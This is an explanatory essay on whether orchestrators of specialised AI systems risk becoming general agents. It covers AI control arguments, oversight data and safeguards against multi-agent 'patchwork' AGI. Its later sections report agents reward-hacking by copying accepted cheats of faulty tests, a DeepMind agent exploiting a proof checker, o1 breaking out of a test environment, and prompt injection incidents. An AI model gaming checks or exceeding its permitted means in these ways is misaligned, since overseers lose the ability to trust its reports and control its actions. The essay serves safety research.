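It isn't clear how many leading products use trained orchestrators. The May 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found that the makers of Kimi Agent Swarm had described training their orchestrator, while OpenAI and Anthropic had not said whether they trained theirs.

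### Where a small orchestrator gets its breadth

These orchestrators are small, but they are built from general language models that can already read almost any request, so they aren't narrow in the way a plant identifier is. Fugu only outputs a choice of worker, but it accepts every kind of input.

In ToolOrchestra, about four-fifths of Qwen3-8B's total gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from access to larger models, and one-fifth from training it to use them well. Before this training, it scored 4.7% with search and code tools, and 30.6% when it could also call larger models. Training then raised the score to 37.1%.

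The orchestrator's score fell from 37.1% to 22.0% when the larger models were replaced with a set that it had never used and that didn't include GPT-5. The untrained version fell by a similar amount, from 30.6% to 12.6%, so weaker models probably explain most of the drop. Much of the small orchestrator's generality therefore comes from the larger models it calls.

The orchestration layer still needs some general ability of its own. Nielsen and colleagues trained a second Conductor with 3 billion parameters, and it learned to pick the same workers as the 7-billion version. But the larger one scored higher on programming, which the researchers attribute to better instructions. An orchestrator may need little general ability to choose a system, but more to explain an unfamiliar task to it.

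The missing experiment would use only narrow workers. The orchestrator would then have to interpret the clinic request and resolve the conflicting dates itself, because it could not pass the difficult thinking to a general model. Nielsen and colleagues call workers from fields such as biology and robotics an unexplored extension of their method. A small model's poor score on academic questions gives little reason to expect it to succeed on a request that crosses several unfamiliar fields. The score doesn't prove that the model would fail, since a coordinator can manage chemists without knowing much chemistry, as in Drexler's chemical plant.

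Current training also does little to teach an orchestrator to say when it can't do a job. In both ToolOrchestra and the Conductor, a refusal gets no more reward than a wrong answer. ToolOrchestra also removed artificial tasks that language models had failed in eight attempts, so its orchestrator was trained on few impossible requests. Developers could add such requests and reward correct refusals. Training an orchestrator on whole projects like the clinic would be much harder, because it may take years to find out whether opening the clinic was a good decision.

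### Leaving the coordination to people

People could take over the functions that need broad knowledge. They can interpret a vague aim, question a plausible forecast and hire an architect, so this arrangement covers more unfamiliar work than any orchestrator tested so far. Its main drawback is that it is slower. The ToolOrchestra model made about eight calls per task, so if a person spent five minutes on each, a question that now takes about 8 minutes would take nearly 50.

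Human coordination would then limit how fast a job could be done. If it takes a tenth of a job's current time, the job can't become more than ten times faster, however fast the specialised systems get. Workers displaced from other tasks could become coordinators, which would let more jobs run at once. But adding coordinators wouldn't make a single job faster if each decision depended on the last.

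The delay matters much less when the work is slow. If opening the clinic took ten human decisions of an hour each, they would add little to a project that has to wait months for a licence. Waiting for people would slow research done entirely by software much more, since it could otherwise go through thousands of steps a day. People could supervise only the milestones, but they would then have to trust software to handle everything in between, including any sign that a milestone was wrong.

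### One orchestrator for each industry

Each industry could instead have its own orchestrator, limited to that industry's tasks and systems. Such an orchestrator could be fast, because most of its work would follow known procedures. The AgentOrch results are encouraging, since training on complete workflows raised the accuracy of all five trained models by 7 to 20 points. But each industry would have to pay for its own examples and upkeep, and a small industry might not have enough work to justify the expense.

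This arrangement covers jobs within one industry much better than jobs that span several. The clinic involves health care, property, construction, recruitment and finance. The health-care orchestrator could lead the project and order a building from the property orchestrator, much as a company hires a contractor. This works well if the order can include everything that matters, such as the floor area, the number of exits and the latest opening date, but an orchestrator that covers only health care may leave out the number of exits.

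Problems that cross industries can also end up as nobody's responsibility. The property orchestrator may correctly choose the cheapest site while the recruitment orchestrator correctly reports that few nurses live nearby. One of them, or something above them both, has to compare rent with wages and patients' journeys. If the health-care orchestrator learned to make these decisions for every industry it dealt with, it would gradually become a general one. Otherwise, people would have to handle the jobs that cross industries, which probably include many of the unfamiliar ones.

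### Leaving the coordination to prices

In a market, specialised systems would offer to do parts of a job at a price, and no central orchestrator would need to know what all of them can do. Klein and Wieczorek favour a version of this, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that decentralised systems respond to local information faster than a central planner.

A market handles missing capabilities better than Fugu does. If nobody offers to redesign the building, the gap is obvious, and a high price gives developers a reason to fill it, though a rare task may still attract no offers. Suppliers may also offer to do work they can't do well. To discourage this, buyers would need records of past results, or deposits that a supplier loses if the work fails.

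Software could compare offers within seconds, but writing a precise order and settling disputes can take much longer. Klein and Wieczorek suggest that earlier online marketplaces made it cheaper to find suppliers but left specification, monitoring and disputes to people. They expect AI to take over much of this work. Prices also do little to coordinate the parts of a job. A clinic could get low prices for its lease, licence application and recruitment, but still end up with nurses on staff before it can treat patients, unless someone writes the dates into every contract.

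Klein and Wieczorek's design therefore keeps some central functions. An interface at the top turns what a user wants into instructions. Below it is a thin layer of common protocols and rules, where orchestrators test competing services and send work to the better ones. Specialised agents compete below that layer. The design leaves much of the choice between systems to the market, but the interface still has to work out what a request such as "open a clinic" means before agents can bid for the work.

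## Whether the orchestration layer becomes a general agent

One reason to build a portfolio of specialised systems is to avoid the risks of a general agent. But in the clinic example, the orchestrator has to work out what the company wants, plan steps that nobody has planned before, and direct the systems that find premises, hire nurses and buy equipment. A general agent would do much the same. If the orchestrator can do this for almost any job, it may bring back the risks of a general agent.

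### The argument that the risk only moves

The objection runs as follows:

1. New tasks keep appearing, so a portfolio with nearly complete coverage needs a planner that can handle tasks nobody foresaw.
2. The planner can call every system in the portfolio.
3. The planner and the systems together can therefore do whatever a general agent can do.
4. A general agent is dangerous because of what it can do.
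5. The danger has therefore moved into the orchestration layer and has not gone away.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that new tasks require a general planner. Small trained orchestrators have directed larger models well, but they got much of their breadth from general models. People could do the planning instead, though more slowly. Designers choose whether the planner can call every system, and anyone with access to its permissions can check. The claim that the planner and systems together match a general agent is nearly true by definition, but it still needs testing, because hand-offs lose information and a planner can use good systems poorly.

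People disagree most about whether the danger comes from ability alone. Two systems that can do the same things may differ in their goals, how long they pursue them, what they remember and who can stop them.

Ngo made an early version of this argument in *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's report. Ngo imagines an "overseer service" that developers train to combine other services for arbitrary tasks. If some combination of services works well for most complex tasks, an overseer with its own goals could use the same services to achieve those goals. Ngo accepts that developers can keep many services focused on short tasks, but an overseer is harder to confine because it has to carry out and monitor long plans. Its training would probably need very long episodes (complete attempts at a task), and a system trained on year-long projects learns to act for results a year away.

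### Six properties to check

An orchestrator can resemble a general agent in some ways but not others. The table compares three kinds of orchestrator on six properties that affect the risk. The orchestrator in the middle column starts when a job starts and shuts down when the job ends.

| Property | Fixed workflow | Orchestrator for one job | Permanent company-wide orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
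| Breadth of reachable actions | The steps a programmer wrote | Any combination of the systems assigned to the job | Any combination of the company's systems |
| Lasting goals | None | The goal ends with the job | An open-ended aim, such as higher profits |
| Planning horizon | None, since the plan already exists | Until the job's deadline | Years |
| Memory across jobs | None, apart from logs | None, unless someone saves it | Past jobs, customers and staff |
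| Permissions | What each step needs | A budget and access for one job | Standing access to accounts, contracts and records |
| Ability to change itself or create systems | None | Can ask for a new system | Can order new systems and may revise its own instructions |

Breadth matters partly because it makes plans hard to review. An orchestrator that makes ten calls, each to one of five systems, has about 9.8 million possible plans (5¹⁰). With 1,000 systems, it has 10³⁰. Nearly all of those plans would be useless, but nobody could inspect them all in advance the way a programmer can inspect a short fixed workflow.

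Many different goals give an agent reason to gain resources and keep running, because both help with almost anything. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. These reasons persist longer when the goal is a lasting one. An orchestrator whose goal is to open a clinic has no reason to keep running once the clinic opens, but one told to keep raising profits still has a reason to be running next year.

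The properties also affect one another. A long planning horizon matters less if the orchestrator loses its permissions after every job, and broad permissions matter more if it can create systems with permissions of their own. A job can also be so large that the distinction between the last two columns disappears, as with "Run our clinics for the next ten years", which is formally a single job.

Several of these properties are visible in code and settings. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes scoring orchestration code on the impact a system can have and on the oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with AutoGen, a toolkit for agent teams. Inspecting the code takes fewer resources than running the agent and is safer. Code can show what an orchestrator may access and whether it saves its memory, but it is less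 informative about goals. An inspector can read the written instructions, but a trained model may have learned to pursue something slightly different. This matters because the dispute depends most on whether the orchestrator has lasting goals.

### Drexler's case that services need not add up to an agent

In his 2019 report, Drexler agrees that a full set of services could do anything a general agent could, but denies that it would therefore behave like one. His argument starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory. Under this theorem, if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In informal discussions of AI safety, people often assumed that a system made of such agents would itself act as a single agent.

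Drexler replies that a single service can easily be consistent without having any ambitions in the world. A system that never acts, or acts only once, meets the conditions for consistency. A collection of services need not be consistent.

For example, suppose three systems choose among three sites for the clinic by majority vote. The property system ranks them A, B, C, the hiring system ranks them B, C, A, and the licensing system ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

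But no company would put up with a portfolio that kept reversing its decisions about the site. The orchestrator has to resolve such conflicts, and the better it does so, the more the whole portfolio acts as if it had one set of priorities. Drexler's point therefore shows that a set of services doesn't have to be a single agent. It is less reassuring about a set with a strong orchestrator, and a set with inconsistent priorities can also do harm.

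Drexler would also divide up the planning. In the report's main example, engineering design, one system discusses what a client wants and another turns the answer into technical specifications. Other systems generate, simulate and score designs, and still others look for risks the designers missed. For the clinic, one system could propose sites and timetables, a second could criticise them, a third could predict which consequences people would object to, and a manager could choose. A client who distrusts one system's advice can ask a competing system, which isn't possible if a single agent does everything.

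Even a goal as broad as curing cancer doesn't have to be given to one system. Researchers had warned that an agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler points out that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money. Separate systems could do these tasks, and laws and institutional rules already require human oversight in areas such as clinical treatment.

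Drexler expects training to keep each system focused, because computation spent on anything outside the task is wasted. This seems right for a component that simulates buildings, but it is less convincing for an orchestrator. A bigger budget or wider access would help an orchestrator with almost any job, so trying to get them might count as part of the task.

### Scoring advice, and who makes the decision

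Dividing up the planning works only if the system that proposes plans has no reason to manipulate the managers who choose between them. Drexler suggests scoring each plan by how well it would turn out if managers adopted it, ignoring the chance that they will. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while plan B would be worth 7 and has a 90% chance. A system scored on actual results would propose B, because 0.9 × 7 is 6.3 and 0.5 × 10 is 5. It could score higher still by hiding A's drawbacks so that managers were sure to accept it. A system scored on how much each plan would be worth if adopted would propose A and gain nothing from persuasion.

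This removes one incentive to mislead people, but Drexler notes that if developers compete for customers, the market may still favour systems whose advice is appealing rather than good.

Drexler also expects people to keep the most important decisions. Competition will probably force companies and armies to let AI make fast, tactical decisions, such as how to guide missiles or trade shares. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. People can keep the choice and still respond quickly, because they can approve a strategy that includes very fast actions. For example, planners have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, but it provides for a swift counterstrike. Drexler thinks leaders would gain little by giving up strategic decisions and would take on more risk.

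Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. People could deliberately combine services into a general agent, and he thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. Services might also interact to produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He considers systems built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, a particularly difficult problem. His overall claim is that safer designs exist and that people have good reasons to choose them, which is much weaker than claiming that an orchestration layer can't become a general agent.

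### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people won't stick with the safer designs. In this essay, a tool AI only supplies information and people carry out the actions, while an agent AI acts by itself. ("Want" is a figure of speech for pressures on the people who build and buy AI.)

Human checks limit how much a job can be sped up, which creates pressure to reduce them. High-frequency trading firms therefore can't involve people much, which also makes it harder for people to step in before losses mount.

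Gwern also describes how the human contribution shrank in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used programs to check for blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games. The remaining human contribution is mostly preparing openings.

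This is a problem for Drexler's idea of people choosing from a list of excellent options, because in chess, letting people choose eventually made the results worse. But chess players all agree on what counts as winning. Choosing between a cheap clinic and one closer to poor neighbourhoods depends on what the company and the public value, so a better planner doesn't make the human choice redundant. People will probably lose their role in finding the best way to reach a fixed goal before they lose their role in setting the goal.

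Companies often have something like a fixed goal. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on how another system carries it out. The company then has no reason to keep the executive. Its narrow systems merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with the unbounded goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

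Gwern's other argument is that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If *T* is the set of strategies available to the tool, *A* is the larger set available to the agent, and *V* measures performance, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. As Gwern acknowledges, it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. The agent's larger set of strategies also contains worse ones, and training may not find the best.

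The essay gives many examples of AI systems that do better because they make choices while they learn or compute. They can select which examples to learn from, spend more computation on hard cases or search for better network designs. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself. These examples show that choosing is useful, but the choices can be very limited in scope, as with AlphaGo, whose moves affected only a Go board. In Drexler's model, separate development services could make many of the choices about data and design. This half of the argument therefore gives little support to a permanent orchestrator with access to a company's bank account, although the economic half gives much more.

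Other writers argue that planning in particular might lead to agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources its owner controls. The AI itself is one of the most effective of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. GPT-5, acting as an orchestrator, favoured itself in a much more mundane way when Su and colleagues let it choose among four models. A person could still reject a plan that gives the planner more power, but only if they noticed that it did so.

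*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't simply decide to make a docile tool, because training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It mentions OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. This one case is weak evidence about goals that last from job to job, but it does show that a system can go beyond its intended means even when its goal has a clear end. Orchestrators seem especially exposed to this because developers have reason to train them on long, difficult jobs.

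Harmless planners might also become dangerous later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that good planning tools can't threaten humanity directly but would speed things up for agents when those arrive. It considers whether researchers should develop agents sooner, before better planners accumulate. That would be risky, but the underlying point is sound, because someone can connect a set of safe services to a less safe orchestrator.

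### How much authority orchestrators have in practice

The orchestrators in the products that Pan and colleagues studied in 2025 had little authority. Only one of the 20 teams they interviewed let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated sandbox, where its changes had to pass checks before they reached the real system. In the survey, 47% of agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person stepped in. Some teams limited their agents to reading data, and others gave an agent the same access rights as its user.

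Waiting for people was also less of a problem than the trading example suggests. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Teams reported that these agents were still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. The pressure to remove people is therefore strong in trading but much weaker in jobs such as preparing insurance approvals.

The 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues had more freedom, partly because the index covers only highly agentic products. Its scale runs from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents typically operated at level 4 or 5. Business platforms scored 1 or 2 while someone was designing an agent, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a database change could start the finished agent, with no person involved in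 the task.

Such an agent falls between two columns of the table. Each run is a short job, but the agent keeps its permissions and can start again at any time. Stopping it may also be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products, but none for four products that ran without supervision. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

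Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents built on Anthropic's models. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. The study looked at each action separately, so it couldn't detect a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

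Human involvement fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in, not simply a loss of control.

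Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which software called a classifier decides which actions to block, the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes. The most productive programmers may have switched first, so auto mode probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Even so, a gap that large shows why a company might drop step-by-step approval.

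The same change partly tests Drexler's prediction that people will give up tactical decisions and keep strategic ones. Hyrax, a website that describes Anthropic's data, reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, so they evidently still made real decisions about plans. But coding plans are small and easy to revise, and people may behave differently when an orchestrator plans a company's next five years.

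Most of the misbehaviour on record doesn't involve lasting goals. Staufer and colleagues found reported incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 products they studied. The documented incidents were mostly in browser agents and involved prompt injection, in which an agent treats text from an outsider, such as a malicious web page, as instructions. An orchestrator with wide permissions can therefore do harm without any aims of its own. Anyone who can influence the planner gains access to many systems, which supports the relocation argument in a way that Drexler's points about goals don't address.

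There is much less evidence on lasting goals. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from developers' own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) states that in most deployed designs, users and other agents typically don't know that an orchestrator exists, even though it may filter or edit their messages. Developers hide it to keep the product simple, but users can't question a plan if they don't know what produced it. None of these studies examines a permanent orchestrator that runs an entire company, so they can't show whether one would develop the goals that Ngo fears.

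### What limits on the orchestrator would cost

Developers can keep an orchestrator closer to the middle column of the table than to the last one, for example by making its goal and memory expire after each job. But then the orchestrator for the third clinic wouldn't know what went wrong with the second. Drexler's engineering example includes a compromise, a shared library of past designs. People could read the library and delete parts of it, which is harder with memories inside a model. The library would still leave out much of what the orchestrator learned, such as which builder tends to finish late, and a competitor whose orchestrator remembered everything would improve faster.

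Separate permissions limit the damage that one orchestrator can do. The clinic's planner might be able to request a payment but not make it, and a system that creates new services might be unable to decide what those services can access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback for sandboxes, which are safe but need new settings for each new capability. A portfolio adds capabilities all the time. If 1,000 new systems a year each needed two hours of configuration, the work would occupy one person full time. A large company could afford that, but settings that are too strict block useful work, and the quickest remedy is to grant broader access.

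A company can have an independent system check the plan before anyone acts on it. This takes extra computation and time, and it works best if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the planner. Drexler considers diversity among AI systems essential for such checks, but it may be hard to achieve because nearly all the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues relied on the same three families of models. A company that wants an independent checker may have to pay for a second supplier, or use a model that is worse at the task but fails in different ways.

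Human approval takes the least labour if it covers only irreversible actions, such as signing a lease or sending money abroad. Suppose a portfolio takes a million actions a day and each approval takes two minutes. Approving everything would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. If 0.8% of the actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, about 33 people could do it. Something still has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a series of reversible actions can add up to a commitment that is hard to undo.

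Human approval also depends on people paying attention. In tests that Hyrax describes, human testers caught only 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests. These were coding commands, and a manager who approves three leases a year would probably read each lease more carefully. The results favour asking people about a few important decisions and leaving routine checks to software.

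All these limits make the system slower or more expensive, so competition can push developers to loosen them. The orchestrator may become a general agent in small steps. *ORCH* (2026) presents an orchestrator that follows fixed rules, and suggests as future work replacing its routing rule with a learned policy that adapts better. Each step like this can be sensible by itself, but together they turn a workflow that a programmer can read into a planner that nobody fully understands.

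Developers currently have commercial reasons to limit their agents. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave up some capability because they didn't trust their agents to work reliably. That reason will weaken as agents make fewer mistakes, even if their greater authority means a rare failure could do more damage. A company that limits its agents bears the full loss itself, but other people may suffer much of the harm if the agents fail.

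Companies have reasons to keep separate permissions even if they never worry about general agents, because these also protect against theft and ordinary errors. Expiring memory and frequent approvals slow down every job and have fewer other benefits, so companies will probably drop these limits first unless laws or customers require them.

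## Risks and rules when no single part is general

Limits on an orchestrator help only if the system has one that somebody controls. General ability might emerge from a network of agents with many owners and nobody directing the whole. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this patchwork AGI. In their hypothesis, the network can do all the tasks that people routinely do, although no single agent in it can do them all. Other dangers don't require general ability. Laws that assess AI one system at a time may miss both these dangers and those of patchwork AGI.

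### How a patchwork could form

In the clinic example, the licence application failed because the building had only one exit. The licensing agent could hire an architect agent from another company, and the architect agent could buy calculations from an engineering agent. Agents could also borrow skills from one another directly. The network can then redesign buildings, even though nobody set out to build a system that does this.

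Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper, specialised models that are good enough. These specialists supply the skills, and low connection costs let them find and pay one another. If connecting them stays expensive, the network stays sparse and general ability comes later, if at all. If the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. Standards that lower this cost therefore make a planned portfolio more affordable, but they also make an unplanned one more likely.

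People might not notice when a network of specialised agents becomes generally capable. A company that trains one large model can test it before release, but a patchwork of agents has no overall developer and no release date. Testing each agent separately would reveal little about what they can do together, and 1,000 agents can form about 166 million different teams of three. General ability might build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing work among existing agents. The network could also hire people for narrow or physical jobs while setting the goals itself, which might look like ordinary outsourcing from the outside.

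Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

- Groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can do become harder.
- New combinations of agents keep producing new kinds of ability.
- Some agents settle into a stable, closely connected cluster, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".

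The four-agent finance team already meets part of the first condition, and nobody has said how many kinds of task would be enough to meet it. Finding a cluster requires a record of which agents deal with each other, and no one has a complete record for the open internet.

A patchwork of specialised systems could plausibly come before a single general agent, but this is far from certain. When the paper appeared in December 2025, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. Single models have improved greatly since, while experiments keep finding that teams of models lose information when they hand work to one another. The safeguards could still be useful if a general agent came first, because general agents would also trade and work with one another.

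### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents should deal with one another inside a controlled virtual market, protected by four layers of safeguards:

1. Market design. Gates separate the market from the internet, banks and infrastructure. Every agent has a verified human or corporate owner, and puts down a deposit before it takes on risky work. Circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it rises abnormally fast. Agents also pay for harm to others, so one that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays a higher fee.
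2. Safety of each agent. An agent must resist manipulation, stay inside its own sandbox and stop on command, along with any work it has passed to others.
3. Monitoring. Software and trained people look for signs of a patchwork. They keep the exact triggers secret so that agents can't stay just below them.
4. Regulation. Governments assign liability, insurers charge more for riskier agents, and rules stop any one group from gathering too much computing power.

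The layers protect well only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses one dangerous event in ten. If the misses are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one event in 20 exploits a weakness all four share, at least 500 times as many get through. Shared weaknesses are likely if the agents, the AI judges that decide who loses a deposit, and the monitoring software all run on the same few models.

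The market also has what the paper calls a leakage problem. The market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible way out. The proposal relies on people to check important outputs, though the paper acknowledges that agents could produce more than people can check.

Outside a closed market, some of the safeguards work much less well:

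| Safeguard | What it depends on | What happens on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | An operator that can slow every transaction | Agents can carry on through another platform |
| Verified owner | A register that everyone uses | It works only if others refuse to deal with unregistered agents |
| Deposit | A trusted party that holds the money and judges harm | Two companies can agree on one by contract |
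| Stop command | Control over delegated work | It may not reach agents that belong to someone else |
| Search for clusters | A full record of interactions | Each company sees only its own part |
| Liability | An owner whom a court can reach | It works where the owner is known and within reach of the law |

Outside a closed market, safeguards attached to an owner or a contract hold up best. A company's own portfolio of AI systems is much closer to a closed market, since the company controls the permissions and keeps the logs. The proposal therefore fits a planned portfolio better than the many-owner network it was mainly written for.

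Competition would make it harder to bring every agent into a market with safety checks. The checks make agents slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer unchecked agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that let safer agents charge more, which works only if customers value the certificates. Whoever runs the market would also have a lot of power, and a company or even the patchwork of agents itself might gain control of it.

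Still, the paper makes a good case that a network could be easier to govern than one large model. People can record and block messages between agents, while much of what happens inside a model remains hard to interpret.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

Testing agents one at a time can also miss how they behave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used six leading commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

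Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

In most experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. The code was usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the only model used in the first 14 experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

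| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Exposure to a cheat doesn't explain all of the difference. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it. A cleaner estimate of the effect of exposure comes from an experiment that varied how many accepted cheats agents could see in the record. With no accepted cheat in view, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, as did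 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents and 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents. With one in view, the shares were 86%, 58% and 96%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, but mentions a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A model's record in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

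Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because more agents cheat on some problems than on others, but the growth from one round to the next is hard to explain without copying.

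Warnings helped if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. In the networks, warnings kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. A system should therefore delay the "accepted" label until work has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends, and may also need to remove rejected work from view.

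Cheating spread through a group of 100 research agents at Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the software that checked mathematical proofs, and the platform automatically added every accepted proof to a library that the other agents searched for good techniques. The group then "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About 24% of the agents objected by warning others, auditing the false proofs or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also describes bad behaviour spreading through a swarm of OpenAI agents, although the agents that found the shared message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

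### Would it spread among narrow systems?

Vaid's results apply most directly to copies of one general model in different roles, which is how most multi-agent products work. They should apply much less to a set of narrow systems that differ from one another.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The label may act as permission, or the record may supply a method that works. Both explanations require an agent that can read someone else's work and reuse it. A model that reads X-rays can't look through a shared record of code, and neither can fixed software that passes its results along. If a general model directs narrow ones, only the general model and any other language models could copy a cheat this way.

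A trick that works on one task may also be useless on the next. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when they moved to a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were in programming, so nobody knows whether accepting a false invoice would lead a system that writes contracts to cheat too.

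Few narrow systems, however, could notice a cheat or warn anyone about it. An extractor that has learned to satisfy a faulty check would keep doing so, and the next system would use its figures. If developers train specialists on a general model's recorded answers, and a faulty check has accepted some cheats among them, the specialists may also learn those cheats as correct work. Vaid considers it an open question whether cheats in training data would cause lasting misbehaviour.

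### Harm from one powerful specialist

A narrow system can be dangerous simply because it is very good at something. Most of the risks in the section on AI services in Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute don't require a general agent. Criminals could use neutral services to do harm. Other services will please people while harming them, as software that makes games more addictive already does. Governments can try to stop criminals, but Drexler thinks it may be very hard to decide what to do about harmful services that people welcome.

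Jones's warning about weak links applies to specialised AI systems. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering could still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals became brittle in the cold.

The growth model used earlier shows how lopsided this can be. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.2. Making one task ten times as productive raises total output by only 0.25%, while cutting the output of one task to a tenth lowers the total by 68%. A real economy would lose less, because people would move to the damaged task, draw on stocks or find another way to do it, but these responses take time and an attack can be quick.

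A portfolio of specialised systems may be able to do serious harm long before it covers enough tasks to transform economic growth. Restricting general agents wouldn't remove this risk. A system specialised in virology or hacking needs limits on who can use it, however narrow it is.

### Faults that many systems share

Most of the specialised systems in a portfolio may be adapted versions of the same general model. Suppose 1,000 such systems each fail on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, about one fails on a typical day, and the company can work around it. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, all 1,000 fail on the same day, on average once in almost three years. The average number of failures is the same, but the second portfolio is much more dangerous if each task depends on the others.

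Systems that share faults are also less able to check one another. Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report presents diversity as an advantage of services over general agents, which might all reason alike. Much of that advantage disappears if most services are built on the same few models. It isn't clear how often adapted versions of one model make the same mistake, but assuming they don't would be risky.

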